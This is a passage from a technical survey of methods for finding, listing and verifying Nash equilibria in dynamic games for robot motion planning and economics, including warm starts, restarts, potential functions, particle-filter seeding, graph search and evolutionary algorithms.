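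Keeping the states as variables also lets the user supply an initial guess for them. In the example, choosing a sign for each intermediate state selects one of the 1,024 solutions, so a good guess may lead the solver to the right one, though a bad guess can lead it away. ALGAMES gets its initial guess by simulating the cars with no control and ignoring collisions, so a car at the back may drive through the one in front. Such starts are typical of the solver's failures, according to the journal paper, but it failed on only 5 of 1,000 randomly varied merging problems.

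Multiple shooting does not reduce the number of stationary points, and all 1,024 minima remain. Eliminating the states from any solution of the larger system gives a stationary point of the original game, and every stationary point of the original game corresponds to a solution of the larger system. The method makes convergence more reliable and may change which point the solver reaches.

### Replanning from the last solution

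A robot rarely carries out a whole plan. It executes the first control or two, observes what the other players did, and solves the game again over a horizon moved forward in time. Solvers usually start from the previous solution (a **warm start**). Lechardoy and colleagues, for example, shift the old controls forward by one step, set the last control to zero and recompute the states.

Starting from the previous solution saves a lot of time because it is usually close to the new one. ALGAMES updated its plans in about 15 milliseconds on average, while solving from scratch with three players took 89 and 116 milliseconds. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point.

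Warm starting also tends to keep the solver in the same basin of attraction after circumstances have changed. The two-player game gives an extreme case. Suppose the players are at the global equilibrium $(-0.9,-0.9)$ with $b=0.3$, and $b$ falls to 0.1 before the next replan. The profile is now only a local equilibrium, but it is still a stationary point because the stationary points do not depend on $b$. A warm-started solver therefore finds a residual of zero, stops at once and returns $(-0.9,-0.9)$ again, however many times the players replan.

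Staying in one basin can also be useful. In the racing planner of *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024), warm starts stop the plan from alternating between passing on the left and on the right, or between blocking and making way. A car that kept switching between two good plans might complete neither.

The racing solver occasionally failed to converge. The follower would plan to pass on the right, predict that the car ahead would block it, switch to the left, predict a block there too, and so on. The planner then stopped after a fixed number of iterations and used its latest plan. Normal operation resumed within a few replans, as the cars' positions changed.

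Replanning can also bring separate planners into agreement. In the *ALGAMES* experiments, planners that started from different guesses disagreed about the equilibrium in a third of the samples without replanning, but in 2 in 100 with it. Engle and colleagues' robots kept colliding despite replanning, perhaps because each kept choosing the equilibrium it preferred. A local solver doesn't choose equilibria by preference, and once one car has begun to move aside, the new starting positions may lead every planner to the same solution.

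The evidence for harmful lock-in is thinner. Imran and colleagues tested their planner and a simpler one with two robots and a person who ignored the expected equilibrium. Their planner switched to a route around the person, while the simpler planner's solver crashed. This shows the danger of having only one kind of plan, but the simpler planner also steered each robot along a straight line to its goal, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of warm starts. None of these studies measures how often a warm-started planner stays with an equilibrium that is no longer global.

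A new starting guess doesn't always help either. In the games of Salizzoni and colleagues, the final cost can determine which equilibrium results. If the players keep the same final cost and a long horizon, even an exact solver that uses no starting guess will return the same division of work at every replan.

A planner can control how firmly the robots commit to their current routes instead of leaving this to the solver. At each replan, Imran and colleagues solve the game for several combinations of routes and add a fixed penalty for every robot that would change its passing direction. The robots switch only if the new combination still scores better with the penalty included, or if the old one has become impossible. They can change routes often when the penalty is small, but making it large brings back the lock-in.

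A solver can also reuse the previous search without starting from its answer. *Who Plays First?* (2024) plans for robots that commit to their trajectories one after another, and searches a tree of possible orders for the best one. When the robots replan, the part of the tree already explored gives upper and lower bounds on the best achievable cost. The best order is likely to be similar from one replan to the next, so these bounds let the search discard many poor orders early, but it can still switch to a new order when that has become better.

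## Looking for the equilibria that one run misses

A local solver returns at most one answer per run, so the simplest way to look for other equilibria is to run it again from different starting guesses. Restarts are easy to program and can run in parallel, but they cannot show that a list of equilibria is complete. Some methods choose the starting guesses more carefully, and some algorithms find every equilibrium for a few classes of game. Even an incomplete list can help a robot that moves among people, because the robot can compare the listed equilibria with what the people are doing.

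### How many restarts it takes

Suppose a game has six equilibria and each run is equally likely to end at any of them. The first run always finds a new one. Once five are on the list, only one run in six finds the last, which takes six runs on average. Adding up the average waits gives

$$\frac66+\frac65+\frac64+\frac63+\frac62+\frac61=14.7$$

runs to find all six. Ten runs find all six only 27% of the time, and a 95% chance takes 27 runs.

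Basins of attraction are rarely equal in size, which makes the search longer. If one of the six equilibria attracts only 1% of the starting guesses, finding it takes 100 runs on average. A batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 299 runs. That equilibrium may still be the one that matters most, because the size of a basin depends on the solver and the choice of starting guesses, and is a poor guide to what the players will do.

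The list of equilibria may be incomplete even after it stops growing. If $n$ further runs add nothing new, then at the 95% confidence level the missing equilibria could together still attract up to about $3/n$ of the starts, which is 1% after 300 such runs.

A solver may reach some equilibria from almost no starting points. In the two-player game with $x=u^2$ and a large $b$, for example, restarting gradient play will almost never find the equilibrium at $(-0.1,-0.1)$. Newton's method finds it easily, so changing the solver helps more in this game than adding starts.

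Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, carried out a search of this kind for a model of two firms that get chances to enter or leave a market at random times. For each of 100 million combinations of profits, costs and other parameters, they ran Newton's method from 5,000 starting points. The search involved more than 500 billion runs and took about 38 hours on a 48-core machine.

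They found one equilibrium in 96.7% of the games, three in 3.3%, and five or seven in about 1,900 games. Games with more than one equilibrium were much more common where the market was profitable for one firm but not for two. When the firms were also patient and could act reasonably often, 16% of the games had more than one.

Blevins and Jeong could also detect some incomplete lists. Theory suggests that nearly every game of this type has an odd number of equilibria, so an even count means that the search has missed at least one. They added starts whenever the count was even, and also when they found no symmetric equilibrium or only an unstable one. Every final count was odd except in one game, where the search found no equilibria.

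The check cannot detect a missing pair of asymmetric equilibria. The firms are identical, so these equilibria come in mirror-image pairs, and the search adds the mirror image of each one it finds. If the search misses a whole pair, the count is still odd. Blevins and Jeong note that "unique" in their results means only that the search returned a single equilibrium.

Proving that a game has only one equilibrium would remove the need to search for others. Blevins and Jeong derive conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium, but their most general condition holds in only 1% of the games in which they found just one. A narrower result applies to firms that recover their whole entry cost when they leave. For the random shocks usually assumed in such models, it guarantees a single equilibrium if the profit a firm loses to competition is less than 3.68 times the rate at which each firm gets to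 act.

A complete list is also possible only if the equilibria are separate points. *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2009) shows that almost all games in the class it studies have a finite number of isolated Markov perfect equilibria. These are feedback equilibria whose rules depend only on the current state. Games with shared constraints can have a continuum of equilibria, as in the corridor game, where two robots divide 2 metres between them.

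### Searching a potential function

A potential function makes the search more organised by replacing several players' costs with a single function $\Phi$ to minimise. In the two-player game with $x=u^2$, multiplying player 2's cost by $b$ leaves player 2's preferences unchanged and lets player 1's cost serve as $\Phi$ for both players.

Every global minimiser of $\Phi$ is a global Nash equilibrium, because any deviation that helped a player would also lower $\Phi$. By the same argument, every local minimiser is a local equilibrium. But an equilibrium need not be a minimiser, because even when no player can gain by moving alone, $\Phi$ may fall if several move at once.

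In the example, $\Phi$ has its global minimum of 0 at $(1,1)$. Its value at $(-0.9,-0.9)$ is 0.6859, so a search for the global minimum discards that point even when $b$ is above 0.2 and the point is a global equilibrium. Searching for every local minimum, or every stationary point, leads to different mistakes. The table compares the results of each search with the game's global equilibria.

| Search | $b=0.1$ | $b=0.3$ | $b=2$ |
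|---|---|---|---|
| Global minimum of $\Phi$ | finds the only equilibrium | misses $(-0.9,-0.9)$ | misses $(-0.9,-0.9)$ and $(-0.1,-0.1)$ |
| All local minima of $\Phi$ | wrongly includes $(-0.9,-0.9)$ | finds exactly the two equilibria | misses $(-0.1,-0.1)$ |
| All stationary points of $\Phi$ | wrongly includes $(-0.9,-0.9)$ and $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | wrongly includes $(-0.1,-0.1)$ | finds exactly the three equilibria |

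Many collision-avoidance games have a potential function. Qin and colleagues explain that one exists if each player's controls move only that player and every pair's interaction cost is symmetric, meaning that A's cost for being near B equals B's cost for being near A. The potential is the sum of the players' private costs, plus each pair's interaction cost counted once. If this function attains its minimum, the game has an equilibrium.

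The symmetry can be relaxed a little. If one driver weighs every interaction cost twice as heavily as the others, halving that driver's whole cost restores the symmetry.

### Choosing the starting guesses with a particle filter

Bhatt and colleagues designed MultiNash-PF to find several minima of a potential with fewer wasted runs. It applies to robots whose costs depend only on their own trajectories and that interact through constraints such as a minimum distance. The method has five steps:

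1. Add up the robots' costs to get the potential. Each robot pays for its squared distance from a reference path, usually a straight line to its goal, and for its squared control effort.
2. Turn the minimisation into an estimation problem. Imagine that sensors had reported every robot exactly on its reference path at every stage, with no constraint violated. These invented readings are called virtual measurements. Treat the controls and the measurement errors as normally distributed noise. With suitable variances, trajectories with a low cost are then the most probable ones, and each local minimum of the cost becomes a peak in the probability.
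3. Sample complete trajectories, called particles, with a particle filter. The filter extends each trajectory one stage at a time and concentrates on likely next states, so different particles can end up near different peaks.
4. Group similar trajectories and average each group. The measure of similarity is the Fréchet distance, which is the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back.
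5. Start an ordinary constrained solver from each average.

The last step is necessary because the second one only discourages constraint violations, so a particle may cut slightly into an obstacle. The grouping matters because averaging a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right gives a path straight through it, whereas averaging several left paths gives a reasonable starting guess.

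Bhatt and colleagues tested the method on their example of two robots that swap places around a disc-shaped obstacle with a radius of 4 metres. In two of the six equilibria, the robots pass on opposite sides of the obstacle. In the other four, both robots use the same side and one lets the other go first, with one equilibrium for each combination of side and order.

For comparison, they started the same solver from random variations of the reference paths until it had found all six equilibria. They repeated the experiment 100 times, using 50 particles for MultiNash-PF.

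| | Random starts | MultiNash-PF |
|---|---|---|
| Solver runs needed to find all six | 18.64 on average | 6 every time |
| Total time | 6.71 s | 3.36 s |
| Time spent on the particle filter | none | 0.37 s |

If six equilibria were equally likely, finding them all would take 14.7 random runs on average. The observed average of 18.64 is too far above this to be chance, so the basins were probably somewhat unequal, although runs that failed to converge would also raise the average.

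MultiNash-PF needed a third as many runs as the random starts but half as much time, because each of its runs took about 0.50 seconds compared with 0.36. The random starts may have been faster per run because they mostly reach the equilibria that are quickest to compute.

The comparison makes both methods look better in one respect than they would in a new game. The random search stopped as soon as it had found six equilibria, but someone using either method on a new game would not know when to stop. MultiNash-PF found all six in every repeat, which shows that it is reliable in this game, but the method does not prove that there are no others.

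Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the potential need not find every generalised Nash equilibrium, but say that the minima have been enough for their navigation problems. In the corridor example, the potential is $u_1^2+u_2^2$, and its only minima are the two even splits, with shifts of $-1$ and $1$ or of $1$ and $-1$. Shifts of $-0.5$ and $1.5$ are also an equilibrium but not a minimum, because moving both robots half a metre in the same direction lowers the potential from 2.5 to 2. Leaving out the uneven splits may be an advantage for a robot planner, but it may not be when predicting people, since one person often gives way more than the other.

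### Listing the ways to pass

When the alternatives differ in who passes whom on which side, a planner can list them directly. Imran and colleagues do this with homotopy classes. For each robot, their planner places a point on either side of every other robot and joins the points into a network. It lists the routes through the network to the goal and keeps the shortest in each class. The planner then combines one route per robot in every possible way to get the joint candidates, such as the 270 in the five-robot example.

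Solving a game for every candidate would take too long, so the planner ranks them by a quick score that penalises long routes, sharp turns and places where robots would bunch together. Only the top few candidates become starting guesses for a potential game. When the planner solves the game from each guess, it adds constraints that keep every robot on its assigned side of the others.

To see how many candidates they had to keep, Imran and colleagues solved the game for every combination. They ran 100 simulations each with three, four and five robots. The lowest-cost combination always ranked in the top 3 with three robots, the top 8 with four and the top 22 with five. The quick score is therefore useful, but the number of candidates to keep grows fast with the number of robots.

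They then compared the planner with one that solves a similar potential game around straight-line reference paths. Over 100 random scenarios with three robots, the average completion time fell from 17.7 to 16.1 seconds and the robots stayed further apart, although their paths were about 3% longer.

Imran and colleagues do not claim that their solutions are globally optimal, because each class can still contain several local solutions. Their results also fall short of global equilibria because the cost functions change from one candidate game to the next. Each game penalizes a robot for straying from that candidate's reference path, so a robot on a long detour may incur almost no penalty if it follows the detour closely. The planner therefore never tests whether a robot could lower its cost by taking a different route in one fixed game.

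### Methods that can find every equilibrium

Economists often use **path-following**, also called homotopy continuation, which has little to do with the homotopy classes of robot paths. They solve an easy version of the game, then gradually change it into the game of interest while tracking the solution.

In the game with $x=u^2$, multiply the term $(x-1)^2$ in player 1's cost by a number $t$ between 0 and 1. Player 2 still matches player 1, so the stationary points satisfy

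$$4t\,u(u^2-1)+0.36(u-1)=0 .$$

At $t=0$ the only solution is $u=1$. This solution stays at 1 as $t$ rises, so following it to $t=1$ finds only $(1,1)$. The other two solutions appear together at $u=-0.5$ when $t$ reaches 0.36, then move apart to $-0.1$ and $-0.9$ by $t=1$, without ever meeting the path that began at $t=0$.

Path-following is more useful once another method has found one of the missing solutions. For example, starting from $-0.9$ at $t=1$, it can trace the solution back to $t=0.36$, around the bend and forward again to $-0.1$.

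If all the equations are polynomials, one method can find every solution. The equation above has degree three, so it has at most three solutions, counting complex ones. The method starts from a simple cubic whose three complex solutions are known, such as $u^3=1$, and gradually turns it into the equation above, following the solutions as they change. With a suitable random constant in the mixture of the two cubics, the three solution paths almost never meet on the way, and together they reach every solution. The real solutions are the stationary points, and the last step is to check which of them are equilibria.

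A game with $T$ linked copies of this stage gives $T$ cubic equations, so the method has to follow $3^T$ paths. A computer can manage ten stages, but 100 stages need about $5\times10^{47}$ paths. Strong links between the stages can leave only three real solutions, but the method still has to follow the paths that lead to complex ones.

The guarantee also requires the equations to be polynomial. Blevins and Jeong could not use an all-solutions method because their equations contain exponentials. They point out that path-following would have been just another way to search from many starting points.

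Iskhakov, Rust and Schjerning (2015) developed **recursive lexicographical search** for games in which part of the state can only move in one direction. In their main example, two firms compete on price and can invest in better technology, so their production costs can fall but never rise. The game therefore passes through a series of smaller games and never returns to an earlier one.

The algorithm begins with the last of these smaller games and finds all its equilibria. It picks one, which determines what the future is worth to each firm in the preceding game. It solves that game in the same way and works back to the first game, which gives one equilibrium of the whole game. Then it changes one of its picks, re-solves the games that depend on it, and repeats until it has tried every possible combination.

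In the price game, each smaller game reduces to a pair of quadratic equations. Iskhakov and colleagues prove that each smaller game has one, three or five equilibria when the firms move simultaneously, and they compute all of them exactly. Even with a coarse grid of production costs, the whole game has hundreds of millions of equilibria. Just 18 independent choices among three options give 387 million combinations. If the firms take turns and the technology improves in every period, the whole game has only one equilibrium.

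The algorithm needs a finite number of states and a way to find every equilibrium of each smaller game. It doesn't apply to games in which firms can leave a market and come back, like the one Blevins and Jeong studied, because the state can return to an earlier value. A game with a fixed number of stages qualifies in principle, since time only moves forward. But a traffic game has a continuum of states, and even a coarse grid gives far too many combinations to try.

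For games with discrete states and actions, *Computing Equilibria of Dynamic Games* computes bounds on the players' equilibrium payoffs instead of listing equilibria one by one. No equilibrium gives payoffs outside the outer boundary, and every combination of payoffs inside the inner boundary can come from an equilibrium. The gap between the boundaries shows how much remains uncertain, which no number of solver restarts can show. The bounds cover all equilibria in which players do not randomise, including those in which they react to the whole history of play, but they describe only the payoffs and not the strategies.

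### What is hard to compute

Finding one equilibrium and deciding whether there is another are different problems with different known results. These results are for finite games, in which each player has a finite list of options. Such a game always has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, so the question for the first problem is how long it takes to find one.

Finding one equilibrium of a two-player finite game is PPAD-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class PPAD. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Problems in PPAD always have a solution because one end of a path is known, so the path must have another end, which is a solution. However, the path may be exponentially long. With three or more players, the exact equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, so the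 corresponding completeness result is about approximate equilibria.

Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that deciding whether a two-player finite game has a second equilibrium is NP-complete. Checking a proposed second equilibrium is quick, but a fast method that always found one or ruled it out would also give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP, including many in scheduling and logistics. A quick general test for whether a list of equilibria is complete is therefore unlikely to exist.

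Papers on robot planning sometimes blur the distinction. Bhatt and colleagues describe finding all Nash equilibria as PPAD-complete, but that result concerns finding one.

These results describe the worst case, and many individual games are much easier. If two players have eight options each and don't randomise, a computer can quickly check all 64 combinations for equilibria. But in nonlinear dynamic games with continuous controls, even computing one player's best response can be a hard non-convex problem.

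### Working out which equilibrium people are following

A robot that has found several equilibria still has to choose one, and its choice should match the one the people around it are following. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) treats this equilibrium as a hidden quantity that the robot can infer from people's movements.

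Their planner first uses the iterative linear-quadratic method to solve the game from many random S-shaped trajectories. It treats each solution as a hypothesis and gives them all the same initial weight. Every tenth of a second, it updates each solution, predicts everyone's position, and raises or lowers the solution's weight according to how well the prediction fits the observation. If one hypothesis makes each observation 1.5 times as likely as another, ten observations shift the odds between them by a factor of about 58. The planner merges solutions that have become the same, and the robot follows the one with the highest weight.

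Peters and colleagues tested the planner in simulations where players cross a shared space to reach their goals. The tests with two players produced two kinds of solution, which differ in who goes first. Those with three players produced eight. In two of these, everyone circles the centre, either clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, the players cross one after another, in a different order each time.

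The experiments included 100 simulations with three players and 50 starting trajectories, and 100 with five players and 150 starting trajectories. Inference lowered costs for both the robot and the other players, compared with having the robot pick one equilibrium at random and keep to it. In a separate three-player test, inference also made predictions more accurate, mainly in the middle of the ten-second horizon, when the players have to resolve their conflicts.

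The three-player version ran in real time, because updating a solution took just under 2 milliseconds. With five players, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average on a single processor thread, and 19.7 seconds when all 150 solutions needed updating. The robot replans every tenth of a second, so the five-player version was far too slow, although the solutions can be updated in parallel.

The simulated conditions favored the method because the simulated people followed solutions from the same solver, agreed among themselves, and had costs that the robot knew. Peters and colleagues stress that the robot cannot infer an equilibrium that none of its starting trajectories reached. With 50 starts and eight equally likely solutions, the chance of missing any of them is about 1%. But a solution that each start has a 2% chance of reaching would be missed 36% of the time, and the people might be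 following that solution.

*Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) computes a probability distribution over paths for each person instead of a list of separate equilibria. A model trained on recorded trajectories generates a large sample of paths that each person might take if nobody else were there. The method then repeatedly lowers the weights of paths that are likely to conflict with the others' paths. The resulting distribution can include both passing on the left and passing on the right, but changing the weights cannot add a path that was missing from the sample.

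Evidence from real people is limited and mixed. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studies two simulated robot arms that pick up objects in a shared space. Its planner samples eight possible movements for each arm, including staying still, and checks all 64 combinations for equilibria. It chooses among the equilibria using a social norm, which favours letting the arm with the shortest clear path go first, and an estimate of whether the other player tends to insist or yield.

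In 30 trials against simulated people, this planner caused fewer safety stops (which halt the arms just before a collision) than a selfish robot that always chose the equilibrium best for itself. It was also slightly faster. Bansal and colleagues predicted that it would also cause fewer stops than the selfish robot when six real people controlled the other arm, but it had the most stops of all the robots they tested.

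They suggest that people learned to work around the selfish robot because it always behaved the same way, whereas a robot that keeps adapting is harder to learn. The number of stops with the selfish robot fell over successive trials. The robot could also act faster than a person with a gamepad, so waiting for a selfish robot may have been the easiest strategy. The study was too small for tests of statistical significance.

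Bhatt and colleagues had more success using MultiNash-PF on a small wheeled robot that swapped places with a person. The robot computed the yield-right and yield-left equilibria beforehand. As the person walked, it compared their path so far with the two predicted paths, and committed to an equilibrium once one prediction was clearly closer. In all ten trials, it identified the correct equilibrium and reached its goal without a collision.

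Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. The task was also easier than an ordinary encounter, because the researchers asked the person to yield to one side or the other. People who haven't been given a side may hesitate, change their minds or wait to see what the robot does, as the participants with the gamepads could.

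## Testing a candidate against every deviation

Any candidate, whether it comes from one solver run or hundreds, can be tested directly against the definition of a global Nash equilibrium. For each player, the test holds the other players' strategies fixed, finds the lowest cost that player could achieve, and compares it with the player's cost under the candidate. This is difficult because each player's own problem can have several local minima. One recent algorithm restricts robots to a finite set of motions that a computer can search systematically. Evolutionary algorithms search for better strategies at random.

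### The deviation gain

Player $i$'s deviation gain at a profile $\gamma$ is

$$G^i(\gamma)=J^i(\gamma^i,\gamma^{-i})-\min_{\eta}J^i(\eta,\gamma^{-i}),$$

where $\eta$ ranges over every strategy open to player $i$. The gain is never negative, and the profile is a global Nash equilibrium exactly when the gain is zero for every player.

At the point $(-0.9,-0.9)$ in the two-player game with $x=u^2$ and $b=0.1$, player 2's cost is zero, so its gain from deviating is zero. Player 1's cost is 0.6859. If player 1 switches to $u=1$, it reaches its target, and its only remaining cost comes from the mismatch of 1.9 with player 2, which is $0.1\times1.9^2=0.361$. Player 1's gain is therefore at least about 0.325, so the point is not a global equilibrium.

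One deviation that lowers a player's cost is enough to reject a candidate, but accepting it requires showing that no such deviation exists, which a local solver cannot do. With player 2 at $-0.9$, player 1's cost has local minima at $u=-0.9$ and $u\approx0.95$, separated by a maximum near $-0.05$. A solver that starts from the candidate's controls stays at $-0.9$ and returns a gain of zero. When starting points are spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, 47% of them also lead to $-0.9$.

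A local solver can miss the best deviation, so the gain it finds is only a lower bound on what a player could gain by deviating. This also applies to Khakpour and colleagues' check on their simulated drivers, since a wider search might have found more drivers who could gain by deviating, but not fewer.

An upper bound requires some knowledge of the cost between the points that a computer tries. In the example, the slope of player 1's cost never exceeds 1.41 in size between $-1$ and $1$, and outside that range the cost only rises. Suppose a computer evaluates the cost at 21 points spaced 0.1 apart. The lowest value it finds is 0.361, at $u=1$. Every other choice lies within 0.05 of one of those points, so its cost is at least $0.361-0.05\times1.41$, or about 0.29. The gain is therefore between 0.325 and 0.396. (It is actually about 0.334.)

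The same method is infeasible for a long list of controls. In the 20-stage traffic games of Zhang and Tsiotras, each car chooses 40 numbers, and trying 21 values for each would take about $10^{53}$ evaluations. Dynamic programming can make the search manageable if the other cars follow fixed plans. Their positions are then known at every stage, so the car's problem involves only its own four state variables and the time. A grid with 50 values per variable has 6.25 million states per stage, which a computer can handle. A grid for the whole game would need 6.25 million raised to the power of the number of cars. Much of this advantage disappears in a test of a feedback equilibrium, because the other cars react to the deviation and the deviating car's problem has to include their states as well.

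In practice, a user accepts a candidate if every gain is below some tolerance. That can be reasonable, since a player with little to gain may not bother to deviate, but a small gain does not mean that an equilibrium is nearby. With $b=0.19$, player 1's gain at $(-0.9,-0.9)$ is about 0.03, yet the game's only global equilibrium is at $(1,1)$.

### Searching a graph of possible motions

Engle and colleagues build the deviation test into the search for an equilibrium. Their algorithm, Game-Theoretic Nested Search, works in five steps:

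1. Build a graph for each robot. Each node is a state, made up of a position, heading, speed and steering angle. An edge joins two nodes if the robot can drive from one to the other in exactly one second, within its limits on acceleration and steering. A solver computes the motion for each edge from the full nonlinear dynamics, so there is no linear approximation.
2. Combine the graphs. A joint state contains one node for each robot, and a joint move takes every robot along one edge at the same time. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots, so the algorithm creates them only as it needs them.
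3. Search for a joint path to the robots' goals. This outer search uses A*, a standard route-finding method that always extends the path with the lowest estimated total cost. The estimate is the cost so far plus a lower bound on what remains. "Cost" here means a global objective that the user chooses, such as a weighted sum of the robots' own costs.
4. Test each joint path for deviations. An inner search holds all the robots but one to their paths and looks through the remaining robot's graph for a cheaper path that avoids the others. It does this for each robot in turn. If it finds a cheaper path, the algorithm discards the joint path and everything that would have continued it.
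5. Return the first surviving joint path that reaches every robot's goal.

The inner search is much smaller than the outer one because it involves only one robot's graph. It also needs no starting guess, so the answer does not depend on which side of an obstacle a guessed path passes.

The global objective lets the user choose explicitly among equilibria. In a simulated highway merge with three cars, as Engle and colleagues lowered the merging car's priority and raised the penalty for driving close to others, the car went from merging aggressively to yielding first, and then to being too cautious. In an overtaking scenario with oncoming traffic, similar changes made a fast car pass at the first opportunity, wait until the road was clear, or give up. On a racetrack, the car with priority took the inside line at the last turn and won. But one car could not get past at the first corner even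 with the highest priority, which suggests that no equilibrium on the graph allowed it to.

The run times below come from a laptop and leave out the time needed to build the graphs.

| Map | Goal distance | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | 7 | 3.3 s | 396 s |
| Open area | 13 | 1.6 s | 16 s |
| Random obstacles | 7 | 0.05 s | 15 s |
| Random obstacles | 13 | 0.67 s | 12 s |
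| Racetrack | 7 | 0.10 s | 60 s |
| Racetrack | 13 | 0.87 s | 55 s |

More distant goals did not reliably take longer to plan for, which is unusual for a planner. Adding a third robot made the search 10 to about 600 times slower in these cases. The abstract's "mere seconds" therefore fits two robots but usually not three, except at a simple crossroads, where even the largest test took about 12 seconds. Building a graph can also take hours, as it did for overtaking, although the same kind of robot can reuse the graph on the same map.

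### What the guarantee covers

Engle and colleagues state a theorem that their algorithm finds the best equilibrium on the graph, as measured by the global objective. A robot might still do better with a motion that falls between the nodes, such as a turn that starts half a second later, because the inner search considers only motions on the graph. Engle and colleagues expect that finer graphs can approximate continuous motion as closely as desired, but they leave the proof to future work. The theorem also applies only to open-loop play, so it does not cover robots that change their paths when another robot deviates.

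A less obvious restriction is that their inner search considers only paths that end at the same state as the original. Their definition of equilibrium allows a robot to switch to any path of the same length from the same start. In the parked-van example from the first section, the driver's final sideways position would be part of that end state. A driver passing the van at an offset of 1 could save 27 by moving to $-2$, but the inner search would never try that path because it ends at a different state. If a path has only one edge, the robot has no alternative with the same start and end, so every collision-free one-edge path passes the test.

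The algorithm can safely discard partial paths because a deviation must end at the same state as the original. If a robot can improve the first part of its path and still arrive at the same state, it can follow the improved part and then continue as before, so the whole path is not an equilibrium either. This reasoning fails if a deviation may end anywhere. For example, a car that accelerates hard to save time later would seem, over the first second alone, to be better off not accelerating, so the algorithm would discard good paths.

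An extra test could fix this. When a joint path reaches the goals, the algorithm could let each robot deviate to any final state, and resume the search if any robot gains by doing so. A path that passes this wider test also passes the narrower one at every earlier stage, so the inner search would not have removed it.

The same restriction matters for the narrow overtaking manoeuvre described earlier, which Engle and colleagues use to illustrate that a local equilibrium may not correspond to any global one. They do not report testing the local solver's answer against deviations, and their inner search could not have considered overtaking if overtaking left the rear car further ahead at the end.

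The other difficulty is that the outer search keeps only the path with the lowest objective value it has found to each joint state. This is safe in ordinary route-finding, because the remaining distance is the same however the traveller got there. In a game, however, whether a joint path is an equilibrium depends on its whole history, since a robot may deviate from the start.

Suppose robot 2 can reach its next position by an upper or a lower route at the same cost, and the lower route blocks a shortcut for robot 1. If the search tries the upper route first, it keeps that path and drops the lower one. One step later, robot 1 reaches the point where the shortcut would have joined its road. The inner search finds that robot 1 would have done better to take the shortcut, so the algorithm discards the path. The joint path with robot 2 on the lower route could have been an equilibrium, because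 robot 1 would have had no better alternative, but the search has already dropped it. That equilibrium could even have been the best one, for instance if the global objective counts only robot 2's cost and that cost rises when robot 1 takes the shortcut.

The proof of the theorem relies on the optimality of A* and does not cover this case. An older method by LaValle and Hutchinson keeps many candidate paths at each joint state. Engle and colleagues found that their method was up to twice as fast on simple maps and 100 to 1,000 times as fast on dense ones. Some of that speed probably comes from discarding paths that could have mattered.

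The cost function is also puzzling. As printed, a robot's cost is 1 per edge plus a penalty for being close to other robots. The intersection and racetrack scenarios set this penalty to zero, so every path with $n$ edges has cost $n$, and no deviation of the same length can have a lower cost. The inner search would then accept every collision-free path, and the robots' priorities would make no difference, but in the experiments they did. The program therefore probably calculates costs differently, perhaps by adding nothing once a robot has reached its goal.

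The method still explores alternatives at least as well as a local solver. It considers different passing orders and different sides of an obstacle, and its inner search can find improvements far from the candidate. But certifying that no robot can gain requires a separate deviation test on the final answer.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms avoid the graph by searching the controls directly. They keep a population of candidate plans, copy the better ones more often, and change the copies at random. These changes can be large, so a plan may escape a local minimum where a solver that moves downhill would stop.

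Son and Baldick (2004), in *Hybrid coevolutionary programming for Nash equilibrium search in games with local optima*, gave an early theoretical reason for testing a candidate against every deviation. They call points that a local optimiser wrongly identifies as equilibria "local NE traps", and prove that no iterative method based on local optimisation can distinguish them from true equilibria. In the game with $x=u^2$, for example, player 1 is at a local minimum at $(-0.9,-0.9)$ both when $b=0.1$, where the point is a trap, and when $b=0.3$, where it is a global equilibrium.

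Their main application was electricity markets with limited transmission lines. Zhang (2008), in *Electricity Market Analysis with Co-evolutionary Computation*, explains that such limits can give a generating company's profit many local optima. A company might do well by selling a lot at a competitive price, or by selling less once the lines into its area are full and local customers have no other supplier. A search that makes only small changes to one of these strategies would not find the other.

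In coevolution, each player has a separate population of plans, and the algorithm scores each plan against the other players' current best plans. Ozyildirim (1997) had already applied this idea to dynamic games in *A Genetic Game of Trade, Growth and Externalities*, running one genetic algorithm per player and having them exchange their best plans after every generation.

Rezaee's genetic algorithm has the same structure. It writes a player's controls as a string of decimal digits, with one digit for the sign of each control. In each generation it does the following for each player in turn:

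1. Hold the other players to the best plans found so far.
2. Give each of this player's plans a fitness of $C-J^i$, where $C$ is a constant large enough to keep the fitness positive.
3. Choose parents at random, with probability proportional to fitness.
4. Cut pairs of parents at a random point and swap the pieces, then change each digit or control with a small probability, usually between 0.01 and 0.2.
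5. Pass the player's best plan to the others.

The algorithm stops after a set number of generations, or when the best fitness has hardly changed for a while.

The choice of $C$ affects how strongly the algorithm favours good plans. At $(-0.9,-0.9)$ with $b=0.1$, player 1's cost is 0.686, and its best alternative has a cost of 0.352. With $C=2$, the better plan is about 25% more likely to become a parent. With $C=100$, it is only 0.3% more likely, so selection hardly distinguishes the two. The option to always copy the best plan unchanged into the next generation reduces this problem.

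Rezaee's other method is a form of **particle swarm optimisation**, in which each candidate plan is a particle that moves through the space of plans. A particle at $x$ with velocity $v$ moves by

$$v\leftarrow\omega v+c_1r_1(p-x)+c_2r_2(g-x),\qquad x\leftarrow x+v .$$

Here $p$ is the best plan that this particle has found, $g$ is the best that any particle has found, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constant $\omega$ sets how far the particle keeps going in its old direction, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set how strongly $p$ and $g$ attract it. After each move, a local search improves the plan a little. If $g$ stops improving, the algorithm moves some particles at random.

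### Whether random search escapes

These algorithms can leave a local equilibrium if the random search finds the better plan and the players' repeated adjustments then settle.

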